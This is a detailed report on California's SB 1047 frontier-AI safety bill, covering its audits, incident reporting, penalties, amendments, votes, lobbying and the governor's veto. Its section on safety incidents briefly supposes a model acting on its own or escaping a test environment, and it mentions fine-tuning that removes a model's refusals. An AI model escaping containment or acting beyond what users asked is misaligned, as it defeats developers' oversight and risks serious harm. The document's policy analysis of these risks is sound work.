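From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire a third-party auditor each year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the developer's internal controls, listed any violations and recommended improvements. The developer would have had to publish the auditor's report, with the same limited redactions as the protocol.

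The auditor would have checked whether the developer had complied with the bill's duties. The bill did not require the auditor to test the model or certify it as safe, although an auditor could hardly have judged whether the developer had taken reasonable care without looking at its tests. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until 1 January 2027, so the first auditors might have had little guidance beyond their profession's best practices.

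Developers also had to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and to do so in one of four ways:

- the model acted on its own, other than at a user's request;
- someone stole, leaked, maliciously used or gained unauthorised access to the weights, or the weights escaped;
- a technical or administrative control failed critically;
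- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, starting when they learned of it or learned enough to reasonably believe it had happened. An incident could count even if it harmed nobody. But a company whose model broke out of a test environment might have argued that it did not have to report this because the escape did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties.

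### How the attorney general could enforce it

The attorney general could have brought a civil suit over any violation of the bill. The largest penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or property theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, and only if it occurred on or after 1 January 2026. The harm did not have to be a *critical* harm, so a violation that led to one injury could have been enough.

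The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training. The maximum for any later violation would have been 30 per cent. The smallest covered model, trained with just over $100 million of computing, would therefore have carried maximum penalties of a little over $10 million and $30 million.

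A $10 million penalty would have been only 2 per cent of the $500 million in damage that made a cyberattack a critical harm. But the attorney general could also seek monetary and punitive damages, and the bill capped neither. For a company that had contributed to a disaster, these damages would probably have been a much greater threat than the penalty.

Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Calvin noted that existing California law reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury, so one would have been hard to get. A developer that published its protocol late, with no other consequence, might have faced no real sanction.

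In court, much would have depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. The bill listed four considerations, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with other developers would have given each company a reason to keep up with its rivals, but it would also have made a weak protocol easier to defend if the whole industry had weak protocols.

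Tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the bill's supporters argued that none of this was very new. But an injured person suing under existing law would first have to find out what the developer knew and did. SB 1047 would have required developers to record much of that evidence in advance, in published protocols, audit reports and test records.

The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability to a model's users. If related companies had structured themselves to escape liability unreasonably, a court could have held them all responsible.

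### Whistleblowers, computing clusters and the state's role

Under SB 1047, a developer could not have stopped its employees from telling the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that it was breaking the bill's rules, or punished them for doing so. The bill would also have protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to count as a covered model and the employer had broken no law. Contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks would have had the same protection. Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates.

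SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, much as banks check new ones. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose. It would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model and be able to shut down the customer's computing. Operators that broke these rules would have faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Auditors who broke the rules that applied to them would have faced penalties on the same scale.

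A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised the Government Operations Agency's work under the bill. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. By 2027, and every year after, the agency would have had to update the computing thresholds, set binding rules for audits and issue safety guidance, all with the board's approval. Neither body would have had the power to license a model or forbid its release.

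CalCompute, the public computing cluster, was less certain to happen than the rest of the bill. SB 1047 would have created a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, which would preferably sit within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by January 2026. The consortium's work also depended on funding in a future state budget.

### How the text changed between February and August

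The bill was introduced in February 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. The table compares that text with the version the Senate passed in May and the enrolled text of August.

| Provision | February | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations, or enough computing for similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
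| Exemption from most duties | "Positive safety determination" | "Limited duty exemption" | None |
| Standard for the protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| What an unreasonable risk ruled out | Training; commercial, public or widespread use | Training; commercial, public or widespread use | Release; any use beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance |
| Third-party audits | As appropriate | As appropriate | Every year from 2026 |
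| State oversight | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency and Board of Frontier Models |
| Perjury penalty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Basis of the 10 and 30 per cent penalties | Development cost, excluding labour | Development cost, excluding labour | Cost of training compute |

The early versions centred on an exemption from most of the duties for any developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes that phrase from the version that passed the Senate. The developer could make this judgement before training by showing that the model would perform worse than another model known to be safe.

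The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, arguing that a company could not test a model without training it and could not train it without first judging it safe. The second claim was wrong, because a developer without an exemption could still train its model if it met the other duties. But the Assembly committee's staff agreed that judging a model before it existed made little sense, and the committee's amendments in June removed the exemption. This broadened the bill, since every developer of a covered model would now have to follow the full set of rules.

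Before the August amendments, SB 1047 would have required a developer claiming an exemption to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false certificate could have been a crime. The amendments replaced certificates with statements of compliance and created no new criminal liability, although Calvin noted that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies still applied.

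The loss of the Frontier Model Division probably mattered more. This new office in the Department of Technology would have reviewed developers' certificates, advised the attorney general on violations, accredited auditors and charged fees to fund itself. The earlier version of the bill also required developers without an exemption to implement the division's guidance, federal standards and industry best practice, while the final text only required developers to consider guidance. Without the division, the bill had no office whose main job was to watch frontier developers, and the attorney general would have had to find the expertise elsewhere.

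The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the standard's focus from results to conduct. Instead of needing good grounds for believing that its safeguards would work, a developer would have had to behave as a sensible developer would, and might have met the standard even if its safeguards failed. The difference may have been small in practice, because reasonable assurance, as defined in the June text, already did not require full or practical certainty.

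Some amendments strengthened the bill, while others weakened it. Audits became compulsory, and protocols that would have gone only to the state became public. The ban on release also became clearer. Under earlier versions, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the Assembly committee's staff worried that this might only require them to try. However, the August text no longer banned *training* a model because of such a risk and no longer named deletion or full shutdown among the orders a court could make. It also dropped a requirement, unrelated to catastrophic risk, that developers and cluster operators publish uniform prices.

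### One model from training to release

Suppose SB 1047 had become law and a company wanted to train a model with 2×10^26 operations in March 2026. The computing would cost $150 million at average cloud prices, so the law would cover the model. Before training, the company would have to secure its systems, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish its safety protocol, though it could redact some passages. If it rented the computing from a cloud provider, the provider would have to record the company's identity and ask whether it planned to train a covered model.

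Training ends in July, and the company's engineers want to use the model to write code, but they have to wait for the assessment. The tests show that the model can help a trained biologist through several steps towards making a dangerous virus, with advice that an ordinary person could not find elsewhere. The company adds safeguards, tests the model again, records the results and concludes that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The company does not need state officials to agree, and its engineers start using the model in August. Within 30 days of that first use, the chief technology officer signs a statement of compliance and sends it to the attorney general.

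The company releases the model publicly in October, and an auditor reviews the company's compliance before the end of the year. One customer fine-tunes the model for $2 million and takes on no developer duties. Another fine-tunes it with 4×10^25 operations, at a cost of about $30 million, and becomes the developer of a new covered model, which needs its own protocol and audits.

Suppose an intruder had stolen the weights in January 2027. SB 1047 would have required the company to report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the attorney general then found that the company had skipped security measures promised in its protocol, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to $15 million because the violation led to a theft, and up to $45 million for a later violation. If the thief had used the model to cause a disaster, the state could also have sought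 damages. If nobody had broken in, the attorney general would have had to show an imminent risk to public safety to win a penalty for the skipped measures.

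## How SB 1047 passed the legislature

SB 1047 won every vote in the legislature in 2024, but opposition grew through the year. Only one legislator had voted against it before July, while 16 Assembly members and nine senators voted against it in the final floor votes. The table combines records from FastDemocracy and LegiScan's *Votes*.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
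| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate concurrence | 30 | 9 |

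### The Senate in the spring

The bill met little organised resistance at first. In the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis reported that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported it. Its summary of the opposition named only the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations.

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, but seven senators did not vote, so the count makes the bill look slightly more popular than it was. A California bill needs a fixed number of ayes to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, but it does not put the legislator on record as an opponent. Some of the seven may have been away, but others seem to have had doubts. When the Senate voted again in August, the ayes fell by only two while the noes rose by eight, so most of the new opponents had probably not voted in May.

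### The Assembly committees and the whistleblowers

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee heard the bill on 18 June. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, each side had two witnesses with two minutes each, and everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position. With so little time to argue there, both sides made most of their case in letters and in the press.

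The committee's most popular change was probably to expand the bill's whistleblower protections. That June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had asked for stronger protection, because existing law mainly covered people who reported illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Vox had also reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI said it had since removed those terms. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she helped add the protections because people in the industry felt muzzled.

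The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that the large companies said little about the bill's protections for employees who report a possible catastrophe, even in long letters to lawmakers. Google declined to comment on the protections. Opposing them would have been awkward for any company, and accepting them would have required little.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team earlier that year, supported the bill partly for these protections. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early version of an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that safety rules required. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly.

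That seems too optimistic. The most advanced models of June 2024 used only about a tenth of the computing power that triggered the bill's duties, so a model from 2022 would almost certainly have been exempt. The whistleblower protections did cover smaller models, but only when an employee reasonably feared a critical harm, and an unapproved trial in India might not have justified that fear. Kokotajlo himself called the bill a step in the right direction, but not enough.

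### Who supported the bill

The bill's most prominent scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. They endorsed it shortly before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted on it in August. Their support made it harder to dismiss catastrophic risk as a worry of people who did not understand the technology. But equally famous researchers opposed the bill, so legislators had no scientific consensus.

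More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also backed SB 1047, including some from companies that opposed it. They could speak from experience about how the companies worked. Their joint letter asked Newsom to sign the bill, so it came too late to influence the legislature.

Elon Musk endorsed the bill two days before the Assembly's floor vote. Astral Codex Ten expressed the most excitement about this endorsement, because opponents had presented SB 1047 as an attempt by Democrats to stop progress, and nobody could easily say that of Musk. He also ran xAI, which might have had to follow the law. His support was useful political cover, but it was not disinterested, since he had rivals who would have had to follow the law too, and Dan Hendrycks, who directed one of the bill's sponsors, advised xAI.

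The actors' union SAG-AFTRA gave the campaign for SB 1047 influence with Democratic politicians and a lot of publicity. The union's letter to the governor was mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, which the bill did almost nothing about. A later open letter from people in show business focused more directly on the risk of extinction. The bill's supporters in the industry included the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Adam McKay, who directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people ignoring an approaching comet.

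The unions and the AI safety groups therefore supported the bill for different reasons, and the third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, had its own. In its *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), director Teri Olle complained that large technology companies had put profits above the public interest for decades. She could make that argument to a Democratic legislator who had never thought about AI causing human extinction.

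This breadth also won over some of the left-wing press. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, described the fight as one between capitalism and humanity. Socialists had previously accused AI safety advocates of exaggerating the technology's power on behalf of the companies that sold it. Astral Codex Ten wrote that the campaign against those companies had made the accusation less convincing. That is plausible, but two sympathetic magazines are weak evidence of a wider change.

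### The public campaign against it

Public opposition grew much larger after the Senate vote. Meta, Google and Microsoft sent long letters to lawmakers. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and using AI. The start-up incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". OpenAI joined the opposition in August.

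The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the most confrontational part of the campaign against the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, called this part dishonest and said it attracted most of the attention on Twitter, but that the firm was only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the most politically influential. Attention on Twitter is a poor measure of influence in Sacramento, where a company can talk to legislators directly.

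Eminent researchers also opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) named Andrew Ng, who had founded Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li, a professor at Stanford, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist. Ng told the magazine that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. LeCun's employer was fighting the bill, and Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but Li's should have been stated alongside her academic title, and Astral Codex Ten cites a complaint that her widely quoted article against the bill did not mention it.

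### Harm to open models and start-ups

Opponents most often argued that the bill would hurt small companies. The claim that it would hurt them directly was weak, because the final bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and very few start-ups could spend that much. Wiener's supporters repeatedly pointed this out.

The argument that the bill would hurt start-ups indirectly was stronger. Many start-ups build their products on models that larger companies give away, and Meta argued that developers would stop releasing such models if they might be held responsible for everything others did with them. A start-up could therefore lose its supply of free models even if the bill didn't apply to it. Meta had the most to lose, because people had downloaded its open model, Llama, more than 300 million times.

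Li's article went further and said that the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source community. The final text did not support this, because the shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled.

But other parts of the bill did affect open models. The bill required developers to consider in advance how other people might fine-tune a model or remove its safeguards, and barred them from releasing it if the remaining risk of critical harm was unreasonable. If a few hours of cheap fine-tuning could remove a model's refusal to help make a biological weapon, a company offering the model through its own website could still watch for misuse and cut off customers, but a company that had published the weights could do neither. The bill might well have stopped an open release of a sufficiently dangerous model while allowing a closed one.

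Supporters would say that this was the point of the bill, but pointing out that most start-ups wouldn't be covered did not answer Meta's complaint. A better reply was that the restriction would apply only to models that were both very large and dangerous. No known model was large enough in mid-2024, so the restriction would not have affected existing free models.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if SB 1047 passed. Three of the top six open models on a ranking he had helped devise were already Chinese. The bill never became law, and by late 2026 the best open models were Chinese anyway. Other causes were evidently enough to produce the result he feared, though the bill might still have done damage.

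Some opponents also thought the bill would leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies, since only they could afford to comply. But Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which makes it hard to believe that they had designed it for their own benefit. Their opposition does not entirely settle whether the bill would have favored them, because a company can dislike a law even if it burdens its rivals more.

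### Liability for other people's misuse

A related complaint was that the bill regulated models instead of how people used them. Fortune reported that developers feared being held legally liable for what their customers did, including how they modified a model. Many laws regulate use instead. For example, if someone uses a word processor to write a fraudulent contract, the law punishes the fraudster.

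Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied that the bill would hold AI companies to the same standards as the makers of nearly all other American products. He said that "liability is alien to tech" and that this frightened the companies. He was right that manufacturers often have to guard against foreseeable misuse, but few of them sell something that the buyer can copy without limit and turn into a different product at little cost.

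The fear that developers would be held responsible for other people's changes to their models was exaggerated, but it had a basis in the bill. The bill required only reasonable care, and any customer who did enough fine-tuning took on the developer's duties. The original developer still had to guard against cheaper changes, and the Assembly committee's staff doubted that any developer could.

The perjury penalty in earlier versions of the bill applied only to people who lied to the state, not to those who made an honest mistake about future misuse. Y Combinator nonetheless claimed in its letter that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener disputed the claim but dropped the penalty in August anyway.

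The founders' complaint about vague language was stronger. The bill did not specify how large a risk had to be to count as "unreasonable". American negligence law relies on similarly open terms, and courts have spent many decades working out what they mean for cars and medicines. Courts had done almost none of this for AI models, so a company's lawyers would have had little precedent to guide them in the first few years.

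### Whether the risks were speculative

Opponents also asked why California should regulate catastrophes that had never happened. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that many eminent scientists took the risks seriously. He added that people could support the bill without believing in a scenario like *The Terminator*, because a model might do enormous damage by helping hackers or a foreign state disable critical infrastructure, or by helping someone design and use a biological weapon.

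Calvin's description matches the text of the bill. Most of the listed harms could begin with a human criminal, and only one category depended on a model acting largely on its own. The bill also required developers to test whether each model could cause such harm, so a legislator could reasonably vote for it without being sure that any model could.

The critics had a stronger case on cost. A developer of a covered model would have had to write a protocol, secure the model and pay for annual audits even if its tests found nothing dangerous, because the June amendments had removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. The expense would have been small compared with a training cost of more than $100 million, which is probably why this objection persuaded fewer people than the one about open models.

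### State or federal law

OpenAI's main argument in August was that the federal government, not states, should regulate the most powerful models. This is a reasonable argument, since models are sold across the country and federal agencies know far more than California does about biological weapons and attacks by foreign states. If fifty legislatures wrote different rules, companies would also spend much effort reconciling them.

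Wiener, who did not deny that federal action might be desirable, told start-up founders that he was acting because he had no "confidence the federal government is going to act". President Biden had asked Congress to regulate AI, but it had not. The leading companies had promised the White House and several foreign governments that they would test their models, but the promises were voluntary. Wiener said in hearings that nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make profits.

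He also compared SB 1047 with the privacy law that California had passed in 2018 after years of federal inaction. He said technology companies had warned then that everyone would leave the state, but the companies had stayed. The comparison is a better reply to Google's warning about California's reputation than to OpenAI's objection, because a state law can work well and still be a worse arrangement than a national one. But the choice in August 2024 was between a state law and no law, and SB 1047 would not have prevented Congress from replacing it later.

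### Anthropic and the August amendments

Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops frontier models, took a different approach from the other large developers. In July it wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if Wiener made a number of changes, including abolishing the proposed Frontier Model Division. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that he was open to abolishing the division.

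After the August amendments, which removed the division, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill was much improved and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this and parts of the bill still concerned it. Astral Codex Ten counts Anthropic as a supporter from then on, which is a little stronger than what the company wrote.

Even this cautious letter helped Wiener. Anthropic would have had to follow the law and now thought it was probably worth having, so it was harder to claim that no serious developer could accept it. Critics could answer that Anthropic had helped shape the rules to suit itself, but its rivals would have benefited from the same amendments, and Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill.

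Anthropic seems to have gained influence because a concession might change its position on the bill. Wiener had less reason to make concessions to companies that would probably fight the bill anyway. The campaign suffered a major loss by giving up the only office that would have specialised in supervising frontier developers, and the concessions did not win over the bill's main opponents.

### The polls

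Both sides also claimed public support. Opponents published a poll that the blog Astral Codex Ten called badly biased. The blog mockingly paraphrased the poll as asking whether people supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy. People who have never heard of a bill rely heavily on the description they are given, so their answers to a question like that mostly reflect their opinion of bureaucracy.

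Supporters and opponents then worked together on a poll question that both thought fair. With this wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. According to the blog, support was strong among Democrats and Republicans, young and old people, minorities and technology workers.

The jointly worded poll is much better evidence than a poll worded by one side alone. It shows that Californians liked the idea of the bill when they heard a balanced account of it, but not that they cared very much. A legislator has little to fear from voters who agree with a bill but will have forgotten it by election day. Republican politicians do not seem to have felt much pressure, since only two of the 17 Republicans in the Assembly voted for SB 1047.

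### The final votes

The Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its suspense file on 15 August by 11 votes to 3. The Assembly added Wiener's amendments on 19 August and amended the bill again on 22 August. By then, legislators had amended it ten times, five in each chamber.

Steve Bennett, a Democrat from Ventura, presented SB 1047 on the Assembly floor on the afternoon of 28 August. The official vote count, in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), is 48–16. Ghaffary (2024), writing for Bloomberg that evening, reported 41–9, which was probably an early count, since Assembly members can add their votes later in the day if this does not change the outcome. Astral Codex Ten gives 49–15 for the Assembly vote and 29–9 for the Senate's final vote, which was 30–9.

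The website of KUNM, a public radio station in New Mexico, lists an August 2024 NPR story about SB 1047 under the date 6 December 2026. That date is wrong, and the bill has not been revived.

In the Assembly, 48 members voted for SB 1047: 46 Democrats, including Speaker Robert Rivas, and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against it, including Evan Low, whose district was in Silicon Valley.

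Another 15 members did not vote. Two were ill. The other 13 all voted on the bills just before and just after SB 1047, so nearly all of them probably chose not to take a side. Seven of the 13 were Democrats. They may have disliked the bill or wanted to avoid offending either Wiener or the technology companies. If those seven had voted for it, it would have received 55 votes, one more than the Assembly needs to override a veto.

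The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day with 30 votes, three more than it would need to override a veto. The sponsors had won in both chambers against some of the richest companies in the world, though with a weaker bill than the one they had started with in February. The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September. As of mid-August he had not taken a public position on it, but in May he had told an AI symposium that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much.

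## Why the governor vetoed SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In his veto letter to the state Senate (Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*), he agreed with Wiener about the danger but objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. Few of the bill's supporters believed this was his real reason.

### The arguments in the veto message

Newsom wrote that the main question was whether to regulate models based on the cost and computing needed to build them, as SB 1047 did, or based on their actual risks. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law covering only large models could give the public "a false sense of security".

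This argument has some merit. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, so an ability that first appears in a very expensive model may later reach a cheap one. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a newsletter article by TheZvi that otherwise attacks the veto, quotes a comment by Ashwinee Panda making this point in Newsom's favour. But the possibility of dangerous small models is a reason to add rules for them, and only a weak reason to have none for the large models where such abilities would probably appear first.

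Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people use a system. SB 1047 would not have covered a small model that helped run an electrical grid, but it would have applied, in his words, "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model that answered customers' questions about their orders.

This argument works for harms that depend on the setting, such as a wrong medical decision, but much less well for the bill's critical harms. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* gives the example of al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's models for terrorism. A rule on the use of AI would apply to al-Qaeda, which would not obey it. Newsom's description of the bill was also misleading, because SB 1047 did not set standards for particular functions. The developer would have had to assess the model before using or releasing it, but a shop that then used the model for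 customer service would have had no duties under the bill.

His last objection was that the bill did not draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, presumably meaning a study of how quickly its abilities were growing and in what direction. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was writing guidance on national security risks, and to his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure. Legislators who acted before this work was finished might choose the wrong threshold. SB 1047 partly allowed for that, since a state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027. The tests the bill required would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted.

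Elsewhere in the message, he rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and he wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", although a duty to adopt them was central to the bill he was vetoing. He did not mention audits, nor did he mention open models or developers' liability, which opponents had argued about all summer.

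Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, took the veto message more or less at face value, as support for the bill's aims but a preference for another method. But Wiener complained in a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

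### The congressional letter and Pelosi's statement

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Newsom to ask for a veto. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group. The others were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called their intervention over a state bill "a rare move".

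According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, the eight members wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were still at an early stage. They thought the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring misinformation and deepfakes. They also considered it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users did with a model, and feared the bill would hurt the state's economy.

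In his message, Newsom asked for evidence and preferred to deal with known harms, as the representatives had in their letter. After the veto, Lofgren said that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data", which is close to his wording (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*). She added that the federal government should handle the issue, a position Newsom had just declined to take. The representatives may have persuaded him, or they may only have given him respectable arguments for a decision he would have made anyway.

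The eight sent their letter on the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill, before Wiener's amendments went into the text, which may explain one dispute about the letter's accuracy. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, accuses several of the signers of falsely claiming that developers would have to follow guidance that did not exist. The final bill only required developers to consider guidance, but earlier versions had required some of them to implement it, so part of the claim may have been out of date.

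Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill on 16 August, the day after the letter. She called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and said it would do more harm than good to California's efforts to lead in AI and protect consumers (Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024)). San Francisco Mayor London Breed, normally an ally of Wiener's, also asked for more work on the bill before it went forward.

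Pelosi represented San Francisco and was close to Newsom, so her statement probably had more influence than most. Her motives are less clear. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news report reposted on the blog meetrajeshwar, says many people, whom it does not name, saw her statement as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who might compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied this on the radio, saying her position had "nothing to do with elections" (KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*).

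There is better evidence of a financial interest. The Guardian reported, in an article that Encode reposted, that Pelosi's 2023 financial disclosure listed between $16 million and $80 million in stocks and options held by her husband in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her spokesperson replied that she owned no stocks and had no part in the trades. The disclosure shows that the family had money in AI companies, but not that this affected her opinion of the bill.

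*Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* traces some of the opponents' arguments from Andreessen Horowitz to Fei-Fei Li, then to members of Congress, and then to Pelosi. The later steps are well supported, because both the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement cited Li's article against the bill. The first step is weaker. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's company and made similar arguments before she did, but she could have reached the same view independently.

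### Industry letters and private lobbying

In *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), sent the day after the bill's final vote, the software trade association SIIA and its co-signers warned of damage to innovation, the state's economy and national security. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition including the trade association NetChoice, called the harms the bill targeted "theoretical" and said that nobody had ever used a model of the kind it covered to cause mass casualties. Newsom later contradicted the NetChoice letter by insisting that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

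Much less is publicly known about what people told the governor in private. Most of the speculation concerns Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies and a major Democratic donor. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* lists him among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to help Newsom fight the 2021 recall attempt. Astral Codex Ten puts Conway's gift at $200,000. Capitol Weekly's *Top 100*, a ranking of influential people in state politics, describes him as someone Newsom listens to on technology.

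Conway could therefore probably reach the governor, but the claims about what he did with that access are weaker. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, says only that he "apparently lobbied" against it. Transformer goes further, writing that he reportedly lobbied hard and seemed to threaten Wiener's career, but gives no source. The meetrajeshwar report lists Conway among the investors who fought the bill and notes that he had supported both Newsom and Wiener. His opposition is therefore fairly certain, but none of these accounts cites a document or a named witness showing that he asked Newsom for a veto.

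Transformer also reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom's. Hiring a lobbyist is a more ordinary kind of influence than a donor's threat, and it is easier to check because California requires lobbyists to register. But the hiring does not show what Kinney said to the governor or whether it affected the veto.

Supporters also had access to Newsom. Hollywood celebrities signed a letter to him, and KQED's *California Blinks* reports that both sides lobbied his office heavily during the month he had to decide. At a conference in mid-September, Newsom listened backstage to two AI experts argue for and against signing. He told an interviewer that with a bill like this, the outcome could depend on "who the last person on the call was". He may have been partly joking, but the remark at least encouraged people to lobby him.

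### Whether the size threshold was his real objection

If Newsom disliked the bill's focus on large models, he could have asked Wiener to change it. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with Wiener's office while the bill was going through the legislature. This is only Wiener's account, but Newsom behaved differently over a bill on driverless trucks that he vetoed the same weekend. He said he had offered several amendments to that bill and its backers had refused them.

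Wiener told KQED that he had made his August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor while the state was short of money. The changes included dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division, a specialist regulator. Newsom did not mention the state budget in his veto message. The campaign had given up the regulator without learning what the governor would accept.

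TheZvi argues that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill covering more models. That seems right, since weeks before the veto he had voiced concern about the bill's "chilling effect", and hardly any of its opponents wanted it to cover small developers. After the veto, Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", whom broader rules would have affected.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and keeps its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. It leaves out small, specialised models, as SB 1047 would have, and covers large models even when their users do harmless things with them. Newsom was evidently willing to accept a size threshold in some laws.

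Newsom's defenders can reply that SB 53 requires much less. A company that has to publish its safety plans and report incidents loses little if its large model turns out to be harmless. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, barred some releases and allowed penalties of tens of millions of dollars, so a crude threshold would have done more damage when it covered the wrong model. Newsom could consistently reject such a threshold for strict duties and accept it for light ones. He may also have learned something from the expert working group he set up after the veto.

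This answers his complaint about stringent standards better than his worry about false security. A weak law can give the public as much false reassurance as a strong one, perhaps more. The governor probably cared more about how heavy the bill's duties were, which he hardly discussed in his veto message, than about how the bill chose its targets.

### The economy, donors and the presidency

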